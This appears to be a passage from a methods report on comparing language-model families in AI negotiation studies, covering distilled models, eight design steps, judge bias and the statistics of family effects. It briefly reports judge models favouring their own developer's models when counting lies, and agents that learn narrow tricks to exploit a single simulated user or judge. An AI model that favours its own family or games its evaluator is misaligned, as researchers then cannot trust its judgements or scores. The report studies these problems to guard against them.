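PieArena also contains a possible example of a family habit that could affect results. Claude Opus 4.5 produced its final contract in the required format 68.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.9%, while most other models almost always did. The Claude models often added an explanation after an otherwise correct contract. If a study's software rejects such contracts, researchers could mistake the formatting errors for poor bargaining.

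### A DeepSeek model built from a Llama

DeepSeek has released several models made by training other companies' models on R1's outputs. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, is based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers classify such models in different ways. Hakimov and colleagues used a Llama trained on R1's reasoning as the reasoning version of Llama. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) treats the R1 distillations as a separate family, alongside Llama and Qwen. El Kandoussi lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B as "DeepSeek R1", the name of the much larger model whose outputs it was trained on.

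The usual markers of a family don't all indicate the same family here. Meta supplied the architecture and pretraining, and DeepSeek supplied the last stage of training and the name.

Classifying models by teacher has some support. Rawat and colleagues' method picked R1 out of ten possible teachers for all six of DeepSeek's official distillations. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* also found R1's signature in twelve models that other groups had trained further from two of those distillations. However, the method failed every time it used only R1's final answers, without its written reasoning. R1's influence may therefore lie mainly in how these models reason, though a trace too faint for this method to detect could still affect their decisions.

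Another option is to classify models by starting point. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) counts two models as related only if they come from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a network). By this rule, DeepSeek's distillation of Qwen 1.5B is related to a reasoning model that NVIDIA trained from it, but not to DeepSeek's own 7B distillation.

Bargaining results do not settle whether two versions of a model belong in the same family. de Avila-Armenta and colleagues had nine models negotiate freight rates, each for 40 simulated days as a shipper and 40 as a carrier. As a shipper, Llama 3.3 70B found a carrier on 97% of days and made an average profit of $1,264. DeepSeek's version of the same model found one on only 2.5% of days and made $4, because it was too slow. Its replies took about 92 seconds, over the 90-second limit, on a computer whose graphics card could not hold the whole model.

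The smaller DeepSeek models in that tournament were distilled models built on Qwen, and they did not have this problem. The 7B version made $585 as a shipper, compared with $407 for Qwen2.5 7B and $549 for Llama 3.1 8B. The margins of error overlap, so neither the teacher nor the base model clearly predicted the result.

The Qwen3 models that Bergemann and colleagues trained are a similar hybrid. They bargained differently after imitating R1, then returned to roughly their original surplus shares after a different kind of training. So a model's base and its teacher can both be poor guides to how it bargains after further training.

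A model's family therefore depends on the claim being tested. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B counts as a Llama model for claims about the effects of pretraining and as an R1 model for claims about learned reasoning. In a general comparison of developers, it should not count as a second, independent example of either company's models. It is safest to label it with both its base model and its teacher model.

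Distilled models can also help show why families differ. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists a 7B Qwen and an 8B Llama among the models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. If these two bargained alike but their base models did not, the training on R1's outputs would be the likely cause of the similarity. If each still bargained like its base model, pretraining or the original developer's post-training would be the more likely cause of its behaviour.

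### Choosing a better unit

The family is a reasonable unit for claims about how models divide a surplus or format their answers, as long as several models from the same developer behave alike. It is also the natural unit for asking whether a developer's approach to post-training or safety has a lasting effect. Answering that question requires models from more than one generation, because a behaviour shared by two models released together may disappear in the next release.

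Capability tier is a better unit than model family for studying efficiency and for choosing among one company's products. Tiers are harder to compare across companies, because one developer's cheapest model may match another's flagship, as Google's and Alibaba's did on efficiency in Liang and Xu's experiment.

Generation matters when the finding is old or when developers have changed their training methods since. Its effects are easy to confuse with those of tier. Parikh found that newer releases from six developers gave more conventional answers, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and surprisal. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships with flagships, the correlation weakened to −0.12 and was no longer statistically significant. Within their tiers, GPT and Grok models became more conventional, while Claude's flagships became less so.

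Models are best grouped by reasoning ability when studying arithmetic, and probably also when studying whether they keep to a reservation price. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the two models without reasoning were the only ones with high rates of irrational deals. A researcher can often test the effect of reasoning directly by running one model with reasoning on and off, which is much easier than comparing families.

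Some findings apply only to the exact version tested. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 share a developer and original pretraining but gave very different answers. A firm that automates its purchasing should test the version and settings it will use.

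## Designing a comparison across families

A fair comparison of developers' models takes eight steps, and a mistake at any of them can produce an apparent family effect. Most of the examples below concern whether a warm persona raises the deal rate. The MIT competition suggested that warmth helps GPT-4o-mini close deals, but nobody has tested this properly on other developers' models.

### 1. Write down the claim and the models it covers

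A testable claim specifies the method, the outcome, the situation and the models. "Warmth helps AI negotiators" is too vague. A testable version is "When a deal is possible, adding a friendly paragraph to the prompt makes current chat models reach one more often, by at least 5 percentage points."

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports agreements separately for cases where a profitable price exists and cases where none does. If a researcher pooled the two, a persona that made agents agree to everything, even when no profitable deal was possible, would look like a success.

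Screening can narrow the set of models a study compares. Of the 232 models that responded reliably when Zhu and colleagues screened them, 149 walked away from an impossible deal in all six attempts, and only 20 of those then reached a valid, profitable job agreement in all six attempts. A study should list the dropouts by developer, because if one developer's cheap models drop out more often than another's, that is a difference between families.

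A researcher who chooses the claim after seeing the data can nearly always find some outcome or game in which families differ. The usual sign is that the paper headlines one of many outcomes without explaining the choice. Stating the claim in a dated plan before the first run prevents this.

### 2. Choose families, and at least two models from each

Suppose developer A's flagship closes 85% of deals and developer B's small model closes 70%. The 15-point gap could come from the developer or the size of the model. To separate the two effects, a study needs to test A's small model and B's flagship too. If A's small model closes 71% and B's flagship 84%, the developer accounts for about 1 point and size for about 14.

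Researchers can match model tiers across families by their place in each developer's range, by price or by score on a general test of capability. These methods can produce different matches, so researchers should state in the plan which one they will use. If the claim is about a lasting trait of a developer's models, testing two generations is more useful than testing two tiers. The number of families needed depends on how much they vary, which researchers can estimate in the analysis.

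Near-copies, and models trained on another developer's outputs, should not count as extra examples of a family.

If two models from the same developer differ as much as models from different developers do, the write-up should attribute the results to the individual models instead of their families.

### 3. Run every method on every model

A comparison across families requires running both the plain and the warm prompt on each model. If a researcher runs the warm prompt on Claude and compares the result with a published GPT result for the plain prompt, they can't separate the effect of warmth from the difference between the models.

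All the models should also negotiate the same cases. Zhang and colleagues gave each of 13 models the same 1,800 cases, with the same price limits, urgency and opening side, so no model could do well just by drawing easier cases.

Sometimes a planned difference between conditions never reaches the model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* includes a game in which three agents divide up tasks. The researchers planned three conditions, but the code gave agents the same instructions in all of them. They discovered this only when they reviewed the code, after 23 of 24 trials had failed. Saving the exact text sent to each model makes such a mistake easy to spot.

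Refusals also leave gaps in the data. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested trained agents with nine models playing the user, and refusals by Claude Opus 5 distorted the results on a persuasion exercise. If a model refuses to play a pushy buyer, most of its missing negotiations will be in the pushy condition, so the remaining ones are not a fair sample. Researchers should count refusals for each combination of model and prompt. They should also run the combinations in random order, so that an outage or a silent update does not affect only one model.

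### 4. Choose the counterparts

| Counterpart | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the same model (self-play) | How often two copies agree and how much value they create | How the model does against others |
| A scripted opponent | How models differ when the other side follows identical rules | How other AI agents or people would react |
| Every other model, in both roles (round robin) | How results depend on who is on the other side | How models do against opponents outside the tournament |

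TERMS-Bench, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built, is a good example of a scripted opponent. The script has a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. It never accepts a price beyond its limit. Within the limit, it is more likely to accept if the offer is good, its urgency is high or the deadline is near. If it makes a counteroffer, the new price is

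new price = old price − λ × (old price − limit) + random error

where λ is the fraction of the remaining distance it gives up. A scripted seller that asks $100, has a limit of $60 and a λ of 0.25 will ask for about $90 next. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 puts each move into words but cannot change it.

Twelve of the 13 models closed more than 93% of possible deals, yet their share of the available surplus ranged from 52% to 69%. The exception, GPT-4o-mini, closed 52% and took 19% of the surplus, less than the 39% earned by a simple rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance each round. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came first and third, although the two Claude 4.5 models had done poorly at price haggling in PieArena. The model versions, opponents and reasoning settings all differed, so the contrast can't be attributed to any one of them, but it suggests that a family's rank with one kind of opponent may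 not predict its rank with another.

Zhang and colleagues object to tests between two language models because the result mixes one model's skill with the other's quirks. Negotiating against a script avoids this, but on its own it is a poor test of warmth, because the script's decisions depend on prices and urgency, not on whether the agent is friendly. A warm persona could raise the deal rate only by changing the agent's own offers.

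The wording of the script's messages also comes from a single family. All 13 models took less surplus when the messages revealed the script's stance, and that effect might be larger or smaller if a Claude or Gemini model wrote them.

The number of pairings in a round robin grows with the square of the number of models. Eight models make 64 pairings of buyer and seller, including self-play. A compromise that needs fewer pairings is to test every model, as both buyer and seller, against the same panel of counterparts, with one from each family.

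Using a single counterpart is especially risky when the method involves training. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning against a single language model playing the user. That model tends to repeat its most typical responses, so the agent learns narrow tricks that exploit them and then does worse with other simulated users and with real people. Yu and colleagues call this *simulator collapse*. Success with unfamiliar users rose by up to 9% when the simulated user's responses were made more varied, and by up to 14% when the agent trained against a changing population of simulated users.

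Other studies found the same problem. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained against a DeepSeek model at a low temperature performed worse when GPT-4.1 played the user, while one trained at a higher temperature kept its performance. Even two sizes of model from the same family can differ. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), one agent trained with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the simulated user and another with gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent outscored the other when tested with the user it had trained with, by 3.9 points in one case and 8.8 in the other. These figures are rough because they come from single training runs.

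Choosing the best of many tested prompts carries a similar risk. An advantage that shrinks with a new counterpart is the sign of overfitting. To detect it, researchers should keep at least one family of counterparts out of all training and prompt selection. The trained agents in *MIMESIS* passed this kind of test, with gains under all nine user models, none of which was used to train them.

Results from negotiations between models may also poorly predict results with people. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) found that ordinary simulated users are more cooperative than real ones, so tests against them may overstate deal rates with people.

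Finally, the prompt should not reveal which model is on the other side, because an agent told that it faces a copy of itself may bargain differently for that reason alone. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Kundu and colleagues, some models, including Gemini and Grok, cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

### 5. Set the prompts

Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) cites accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points from changes such as extra spaces, punctuation or the order of examples. In one case, relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that models had seemed to hold.

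Giving every model identical wording therefore biases the comparison, because a researcher who drafts and debugs a prompt on GPT will end up with one that suits GPT. The alternative is equal tuning effort, in which the researcher tries the same number of candidate prompts and practice negotiations with each family, then uses that family's best prompt in the main test. This is fairer to each model, but the families then differ in their prompts as well as their training.

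It is best to report results from both approaches, because they apply to different situations. Suppose family A closes 80% of deals and family B closes 70% with the same prompt, but they close 81% and 80% after the prompt is tuned for each family. A firm switching between them should expect the 10-point gap if it keeps its existing prompt, but almost no gap if it tunes the prompt for the new model.

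Researchers have to tune prompts on separate practice items. The best of ten prompts on a small sample comes first partly by luck, so its score on that sample will be too high. The baseline prompt also needs tuning. If a researcher tunes the warm prompt but not the plain one, part of the apparent benefit of warmth will come from the tuning.

Testing several wordings of the same instruction is an easy safeguard, even without tuning. If one warm paragraph works and three others with the same meaning do not, the effect depends on that paragraph's wording.

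### 6. Fix the settings and the version

Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and each model's highest reasoning effort where available. Liang and Xu used a temperature of 1.0, the usual default, and Zhu and colleagues left both settings at their defaults. A study can use the highest effort to measure what models can do, or the defaults to measure what a typical customer gets.

None of these choices makes the models equal, because one developer's "high" effort setting may involve far more reasoning than another's, and a requested temperature has no effect on some models. Researchers should record the number of tokens each model produces as well as its settings. Running one model per family at two levels of effort shows how much the gap between families depends on effort.

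Tools such as calculators should be available to all the models or to none. A calculator would probably help GPT-4.1, which was poor at arithmetic in PieArena, much more than GPT-5.2. Limits on time and length also need care, because a model that reasons at length may run out of tokens before it makes an offer, leaving empty or unfinished messages.

A model's name may not identify a fixed version. Five of the 13 models that Zhu and colleagues tested had undated identifiers, which the provider can point to an updated model without notice. Whether Grok 4.1 Fast used reasoning also depended on a default setting at OpenRouter, the service that supplied the models. Dated identifiers fix the version where they exist. Where they don't, repeating 50 of the first day's negotiations on the last day will reveal a large change.

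### 7. Separate format failures from bargaining

A negotiation that ends in a deal has not failed, even if the software cannot read the deal. This breakdown from Zhu and colleagues shows that the Claude models' habit of adding explanations to their contracts in PieArena was a problem mainly in the exercises with several terms.

| Model | Valid format, price only | Valid format, several terms | Deal rate, several terms |
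|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.1% | 55.4% | 94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.5% | 49.8% | 93.8% |

The software could repair most of these contracts, so the deal rates stayed high. Without the repair, Claude would have appeared to close only about half of its deals in the same transcripts.

A parser caused a false gap of this kind in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*. In free conversation, Llama 3.1 8B appeared to reach agreement 70% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 93.3%. After fixing the software, the researchers ran Llama 3.1 again and got 90%. They read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements. In one, the agent wrote "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms instead of on its own line. The corrected rate was about 97%, slightly above Llama 4 Scout's.

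The safest approach is to have agents make and accept offers through separate commands, and to give every model one chance to correct a command the software cannot read. Each negotiation should then get one of six labels: deal, walked away, out of time, unreadable, refused or technical error. Reporting the deal rate with and without unreadable cases shows how much they affect it. Someone should also read a sample of failures from every model. If one family's failures all have the same odd format, the software is probably the cause.

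Successful deals need checking as well. Liang and Xu found four contracts in which GPT-4o-mini had put a price per unit in the field for the total payment. Correcting them changed the average surplus shares by at most 0.2 points, but in a smaller study four such errors could matter.

### 8. Check judges and extractors for bias

Software can score a price without any judgement, but extracting terms from free text requires a language model, as does judging qualities such as honesty or warmth. In either role, the model could favour others from its own family.

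Liang and Xu used GPT-4o-mini to extract the terms of deals, including deals between OpenAI models. They then repeated the extraction on 300 cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer had no models in the experiment. These cases included all 24 negotiations that had run out of time, the two deals GPT-4o-mini had failed to read, and a random sample balanced across models. The two sets of results matched on whether there was a deal in every case, on every quantity, and on all but one payment. This is strong evidence that the extractor did not create the differences between families.

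Judging is harder because a judge model may count lies differently for its own developer's models. Zhu and colleagues had eight models from six developers count the lies in the same transcripts. After adjusting for each judge's overall strictness, the two GPT judges recorded 6.3 more lies per 100 messages for OpenAI's models than the other judges did. The Grok judge recorded 7.8 fewer for Grok models, and the Claude judge recorded 3.4 fewer for Claude models.

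These biases are large enough to matter for a claim about families. The published lie rates are based on GPT-5's judgements, so they may overstate OpenAI's rates by around 6 points relative to other developers', which is about the whole gap between GPT-5 and Grok 3. Zhu and colleagues consider the biases small because leaving out all judgements of a judge's own family moved no model by more than two places in the ranking.

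The choice of judge mattered even more than favouritism. On 96 transcripts that two people also scored, the correlation with the human lie counts was 0.76 for GPT-5 but only 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.21 for DeepSeek-V3. A judge from an outside family is of little use if it scores lies inaccurately, so researchers should first check candidate judges' scores against those of human readers.

A second judge can also change the size of a result without changing its direction. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro rated how well simulated and real users matched a description, and GPT-5.6 then rated them again. GPT-5.6's scores were 0.07 to 0.11 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, and the order stayed the same. But one type of simulated user's lead over real people fell from 0.07 to 0.03. The study also repeated its main tests with simulated users built on Qwen3, which guards against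 results peculiar to Gemini.

If the method involves training a model against a judge, the final test needs different judges, because the model may have learned only to score well with that judge. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes this precaution.

### A full plan for the warm persona

The study would use a larger and a smaller current model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic (for example, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5), Google and Alibaba. The eight models would haggle over the price of second-hand goods, with six messages for each side.

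The first problem is that in a game like Liang and Xu's, nearly every negotiation ends in a deal, so a persona can barely raise the deal rate. A pilot should therefore narrow the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits until most models close 50% to 80% of possible deals with a plain prompt. The main study would use 50 items, 40 on which a deal is possible and 10 on which it is not.

Each model would get three prompts:

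- *Plain*: the item, the agent's price limit and the rules.
- *Neutral paragraph*: the plain prompt with a paragraph of harmless advice, such as to write clearly and keep track of offers.
- *Warm paragraph*: the plain prompt with a paragraph of the same length that tells the agent to be friendly, thank the other side and show interest in its needs.

The warm paragraph must not mention compromise or flexibility, because that would make it an instruction to concede. It would have four wordings, rotated so that each item is paired with all four.

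Every model would face eight counterparts, as both buyer and seller. Four would be the smaller models from each family, with the plain prompt, and four would be scripts with different levels of urgency and stubbornness. The counterparts would not know which model or prompt they were facing. Agents would make and accept offers through commands, so no judge would be needed to identify deals. A judge checked against human readers would be used only to confirm that the agents told to be warm sounded warmer, because results from a model that ignored the instruction would not show the effect of warmth.

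The researchers would also report results with tuned prompts. For each family, they would try ten warm and ten neutral paragraphs on practice items, then test the best warm one and the best neutral one on the 40 items where a deal is possible.

| Part | Calculation | Negotiations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, model counterparts | 8 models × 3 prompts × 4 counterparts × 2 roles × 50 items | 9,600 | $1,300 |
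| Same wording, scripted counterparts | 8 models × 3 prompts × 4 scripts × 2 roles × 50 items | 9,600 | $780 |
| Choosing tuned wording | 4 families × 20 paragraphs × 40 negotiations | 3,200 | $430 |
| Tuned wording, model counterparts | 8 models × 2 prompts × 4 counterparts × 2 roles × 40 items | 5,120 | $690 |
| Total | | 27,520 | $3,200 |

These rough cost estimates are based on an agent reading 1,500 tokens and writing 600, including its reasoning, for each message. They use Anthropic's input prices for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, with output assumed to cost five times as much as input and other developers assumed to charge similar prices. A negotiation then costs about 11 cents for a larger model's side and 5 cents for a smaller one's. If the models reasoned three times as long, the total would roughly double. Reading a few hundred transcripts by hand could easily cost more than running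 the models.

With the same wording and model counterparts, each model would have, for each prompt, 320 negotiations in which a deal is possible. That gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in a single model. Smaller effects would be detectable only by averaging over several models.

The design can also separate several explanations for a rise in the deal rate:

- If the rate rises with model counterparts but not with scripts, the other side is probably responding to the friendly words.
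- If it rises equally with both, the warm agents are probably conceding more, and their surplus share should fall.
- If it rises only when the counterpart is a GPT model, the effect depends on how that family reacts to warmth.
- If the neutral paragraph works as well as the warm one, the benefit comes from having extra advice and not from warmth.
- If agreements also rise on the 10 impossible items, the persona is causing bad deals.

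### A version for a small budget

A researcher with less money could use one model from each of two developers, both at about the same tier. Each model would negotiate with itself and with the other, in both roles, with the neutral and the warm paragraph. With 40 items on which a deal is possible, this makes 640 negotiations, which would cost about $70 at Sonnet 5.5's prices or less than $5 at the lowest price for Haiku 5.5.

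Each model would have 160 negotiations per prompt, enough to detect a rise of about 13 percentage points from 70%. The study could show that the persona works outside one developer's models, or that it backfires on one of the two models tested. With only one model per developer, it could not show that a difference between the models was due to the developer.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, from August 2026, shows that an even smaller study can detect a large difference between models. It ran 180 negotiations, 30 for each of two models in each of three conditions. It also ran 30 auctions per model in which the best strategy was to bid exactly what the item was worth. Llama 4 Scout did so every time and Llama 3.1 8B only once, a difference far too large to be chance. The corrected deal rates of 97% and 93.3% differ by only one negotiation, so that gap could be chance.

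The researchers had aimed for at least three models from two providers but ended up with two, both from Meta's Llama family. Their results show that two models from the same family can behave very differently, but they don't compare families. Replacing one Llama with a similar-sized model from another developer would have made the study a cross-family test with the same number of negotiations.

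## Analysing the results: telling family effects from method effects

A cross-family experiment produces an average outcome for each combination of family and method. Those averages can differ because of the family, the method, differences in how the method works across families, or chance. Separating these causes shows how far results from a few families can support a claim about language models in general.

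### A formula with five terms

outcome = average + family + method + family-by-method + noise

The invented polite persona from the section on interventions shows what each term means. The table gives deal rates.

| | Family A | Family B | Family C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 70% | 60% | 75% | 68.3% |
| Polite persona | 80% | 50% | 76% | 68.7% |
| Change | +10 | −10 | +1 | +0.3 |
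| Average of both prompts | 75% | 55% | 75.5% | 68.5% |

- *Average:* how often do negotiations end in a deal overall? Here it is 68.5%.
- *Family:* which families close more deals, whatever the prompt? Family B is 13.5 points below the average.
- *Method:* what does the persona do on average across the families? It adds 0.3 points.
- *Family-by-method:* how far does the persona's effect in one family depart from its average effect? It is about 10 points better than average in family A and 10 points worse in family B.
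- *Noise:* how much would the figures change if the researchers ran the same negotiations again?

Anyone who reported only the method term would conclude that politeness has almost no effect, although it changes the deal rate by 10 points in two of the three families. *DEPART* (2026), a study of seven models in 54 languages, had the same problem with real data when it estimated how a model's scores depend on how finely the model splits a language's words into tokens. The relationship was positive in some models and negative in others, so the average effect was near zero. The study therefore estimated a separate effect for each model.

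To test for an interaction between two families, divide the difference between their changes by its standard error:

*z* = (change in A − change in B) / √(SE of A's change² + SE of B's change²)

If the method worked equally well in both families, a value above 2 or below −2 would occur only about 5% of the time.

A common mistake is to compare the two families' p-values instead of testing the difference between their effects. Suppose a persona raises the deal rate by 10 points in family A and 5 points in family B, each with a standard error of 4. The change is statistically significant in A and not in B, but this doesn't show that the persona works only in A. The difference of 5 points has a standard error of 5.7, so *z* is 0.9 and the two effects could easily be equal.

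In Liang and Xu's experiment, for example, removing written messages raised the buyer's share by 9.4 points for GPT-5-mini and lowered it by 5.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash. The reported effect sizes imply standard errors of about 3.2 and 1.7 points, so the difference between the two effects has a *z* of 4.1 and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

That test compares two models. Comparing developers means checking whether the gaps between developers are large relative to the gaps between models from the same developer. The average change was +12 points for OpenAI, −4 for Google and −3 for Alibaba. If the developer made no difference, gaps this large would arise about 4% of the time (an *F* ratio of 5.5). Leaving out the erratic GPT-4o-mini halves OpenAI's average change to 6 points. The evidence stays about as strong, at 3%, because OpenAI's other two models are closer together. This is moderate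 evidence of a family-level interaction. It would be stronger if messaging had been the only change tested, but the experiment also tested removing discounting from the prompts, for which Liang and Xu's own interaction test gave a p-value of 0.087.

The choice of scale can also create or remove an interaction. A rise in the deal rate from 50% to 60% is 7 percentage points larger than a rise from 90% to 93%, but both multiply the odds of a deal by about 1.5. An analysis in percentage points would therefore show an interaction, while a logistic regression, which works with odds, would not. When families start from very different levels, it is best to report results on both scales.

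### How many families are enough?

Suppose researchers measure a method's effect in *F* families, with *n* pairs of negotiations in each. A pair is the same item negotiated once with the method and once without. The variance of the average effect, which is its standard error squared, is

variance = *T*²/*F* + *S*²/(*Fn*)

*T* is the standard deviation of the true effect between families, and *S* is the standard deviation of a single paired difference. Running more negotiations in the same families reduces only the uncertainty that comes from *S*.

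The examples below use *T* = 10 and *S* = 30 percentage points, which are realistic values. In Luca and colleagues' study, a happy persona raised deal rates by an average of 11 points for OpenAI's models, 5 for Google's, 14 for Anthropic's and 27 for DeepSeek's, a standard deviation of 9. When Liang and Xu removed messages, the changes for the three developers also had a standard deviation of 9. The value of *S* is based on the buyer's share among the flagship and mid-tier models in their study, which has a standard deviation of about 30 points. The difference between two paired negotiations has the same standard deviation if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, and a larger one if the correlation is lower.

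With 180,000 pairs from one family, about the number of negotiations in the MIT competition, the standard error is √(10² + 30²/180,000), or 10.0 points. With 500 pairs from each of six families, it falls to 4.1, using a sixtieth of the data. Leaving out *T* would give the single-family study a standard error of 0.07, which is correct for that family but far too small for language models in general.

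The next table divides 3,000 pairs among different numbers of families.

| Families | Pairs in each | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 10.0 | Cannot be calculated |
| 2 | 1,500 | 7.1 | ±90 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5.8 | ±25 |
| 4 | 750 | 5.0 | ±16 |
| 6 | 500 | 4.1 | ±11 |
| 10 | 300 | 3.2 | ±7 |
| 20 | 150 | 2.3 | ±5 |

The intervals for two or three families are wide because the researchers must estimate *T* from those same few families. The *t*-distribution allows for this by multiplying the standard error by 4.3 for three families and 2.6 for six, instead of the usual 2. Even the happy persona, which raised the deal rate of every model tested, has an average effect over the four developers of +14 points with an interval of about ±14.

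One family cannot give any estimate of *T*, because a single effect has no spread. With two or more, the estimate is

*T*² ≈ variance of the measured family effects − *S*²/*n*

Even then the estimate is rough: if three families' effects have a standard deviation of 10, the 95% interval for *T* runs from about 5 to 63. A study of one family could therefore be almost as good as a study of ten if *T* is close to zero, or nearly useless for general claims if *T* is large, and we can't tell which from its own data.

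Differences between models from the same developer add another term, *M*²/(*Fm*), where *M* is their standard deviation and *m* is the number of models per family. The messaging results suggest that *T* is about 8 and *M* about 7. If we ignore noise, three developers with one model each give a standard error of 6.1. Adding a second model from each developer reduces it to 5.4, while adding three new developers reduces it to 4.3. Attributing a difference to the developer still requires a second model from each, but adding developers gives more support to a general claim.

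### The same mistake in psychology

Clark made this argument about words in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies it to claims about GPT-4 and retells his thought experiment. One researcher wants to show that people score higher on some measure with nouns than with verbs. The researcher picks a few of each at random, tests a group of people and finds a significant difference. A second researcher picks other words and finds a significant difference in the opposite direction. Both results are correct for the words tested, but neither shows anything about nouns and verbs in general. Clark called this mistake the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, because the analysis treats the chosen words as if they were the whole language.

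The error can be large. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. In extreme cases, the usual tests falsely detected an effect at least ten times as often as they should. The false positive rate can be even higher in single-family studies. Suppose a method has no effect on average across families, with *T* = 10 and *S* = 30 as before. A study with 500 pairs from one randomly chosen family would still find a statistically significant effect nearly 80% of the time. The effect would usually be real for that family, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to language models in general.

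Yarkoni extended Clark's argument to all of psychology in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022). In the abstract, quoted in *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences*, he argues that a verbal claim and the statistical test behind it should refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, and that most tests in psychology don't meet this condition. The claim "Warmth helps AI negotiators" also fails to meet it if tested only on GPT-4o-mini.

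Brain imaging had a similar problem with the pictures and sounds used as stimuli. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most researchers would doubt a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, but many make the equivalent comparison with stimuli. The same problem applies to the goods in a haggling game as well as to the models, so ten thousand negotiations over the same three bicycles are weak evidence about haggling in general.

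Lin describes an error in language model studies, where researchers analyse 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants. Answers to the same prompt in fresh conversations may be independent draws from that model's possible responses, but they all depend on the same training.

### Splitting nine results into developer and tier

The formula also works with capability tier in place of method. Liang and Xu's nine self-play averages for the buyer's share can be written as

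buyer's share = average + developer + tier + remainder

The overall average is 53.3%. Alibaba's three models average 70.3%, which is 17.0 points higher, while OpenAI's average is 13.5 points lower and Google's is 3.5 points lower. Squaring these gaps, adding them and multiplying by three, because each family has three models, gives 1,444. The squared distances of all nine models from the overall average add up to 2,268, so the developer accounts for 64% of the variation. The same calculation gives 16% for tier, which leaves about 21% that neither explains (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding).

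The remainder contains chance and any interaction between developer and tier. Each average comes from about 240 negotiations, so chance accounts for only about 2 points per model, and most of the remainder reflects real differences between models. The gaps between developers are statistically borderline compared with those differences, because gaps this large would arise about 6% of the time if the developer made no difference.

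Qwen3-Max, whose buyers took 91.4%, accounts for 1,448 of the total variation of 2,268, more than the other eight models combined. The formula predicts a share of 61% for Qwen3-Max when fitted to only those eight, which is 30 points too low.

Without Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's average drops from 70% to 60%, and the apparent tendency of flagships to favour buyers disappears. For OpenAI and Google alone, flagships average 46%, mid-tier models 47% and baselines 42%. The three developers stay in the same order, but the difference between them becomes smaller. It also becomes slightly more certain, because the remaining models fit the formula much better. A difference at least this large would arise by chance 4% of the time, compared with 6% when Qwen3-Max is included.

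These percentages describe differences between model averages. Individual negotiations vary much more, with a standard deviation of 36 points. The developer accounts for about 13% of that variation and patience for about 10%, or 14% if irrational deals are left out. The two factors therefore mattered about equally in this experiment. Liang and Xu could not have seen this in their own decomposition because they left out the developer.

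### Separating strong buyers from soft sellers

In cross-play, a buyer's share depends on both models:

buyer's share = average + buyer's strength + seller's softness

The raw averages in Liang and Xu's cross-play put Gemini 3 Pro ahead of Qwen3-Max as a buyer because Qwen3-Max never bought from its own soft seller. Fitting the formula corrects for this. With three models that each play the other two in both roles, the calculation is short:

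strength = 4/3 × average share won as buyer + 2/3 × average share given away as seller − 2 × overall average

The middle term is the correction, which is largest for the softest seller. For Qwen3-Max, the formula gives 4/3 × 60.15 + 2/3 × 72.7 − 2 × 60.5, or about +8 points. Swapping the two averages in the formula gives a model's softness as a seller.

| Model | Raw average as buyer | Buyer's strength | Seller's softness | Strength minus softness |
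|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | −10 | −9 | −1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | +3 | −7 | +10 |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | +8 | +16 | −8 |

Qwen3-Max is the strongest buyer and by far the weakest seller. As a buyer, it leads Gemini by 5 points, about three times the standard error of that difference. Gemini is still the best choice for a firm that needs one model for both roles, as the last column shows.

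The fitted values match all six cross-play results to within 0.2 points, but this is weak evidence for the formula because it has five free parameters and only six results to fit. The self-play results are a better test because the fit did not use them. The formula's predictions of the buyer's share in self-play were within about 7 points of the actual values: 41% for GPT-5.2 (actual 38%), 56% for Gemini (actual 54%) and 84% for Qwen3-Max (actual 91%).

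Zhu and colleagues gave each model in a PieArena exercise a single skill rating, which assumes that a model is equally good at both roles. When applied to Liang and Xu's six results, a single rating per model is off by 12 points on some of them and would rank Qwen3-Max last as a buyer. A single rating is adequate for ranking models that will play both roles equally often, but a firm that only buys needs a separate rating for each role.

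Psychologists split the outcomes of human interactions in a similar way. In the social relations model, associated with David Kenny, an outcome depends on an *actor effect* (how a person does with partners in general), a *partner effect* (how others do with that person) and a *relationship effect* specific to the pair. Elfenbein, Curhan and colleagues used the model in 2008 to study people who each negotiated with several others, and attributed 46% of the variation in objective results to stable differences between individuals.

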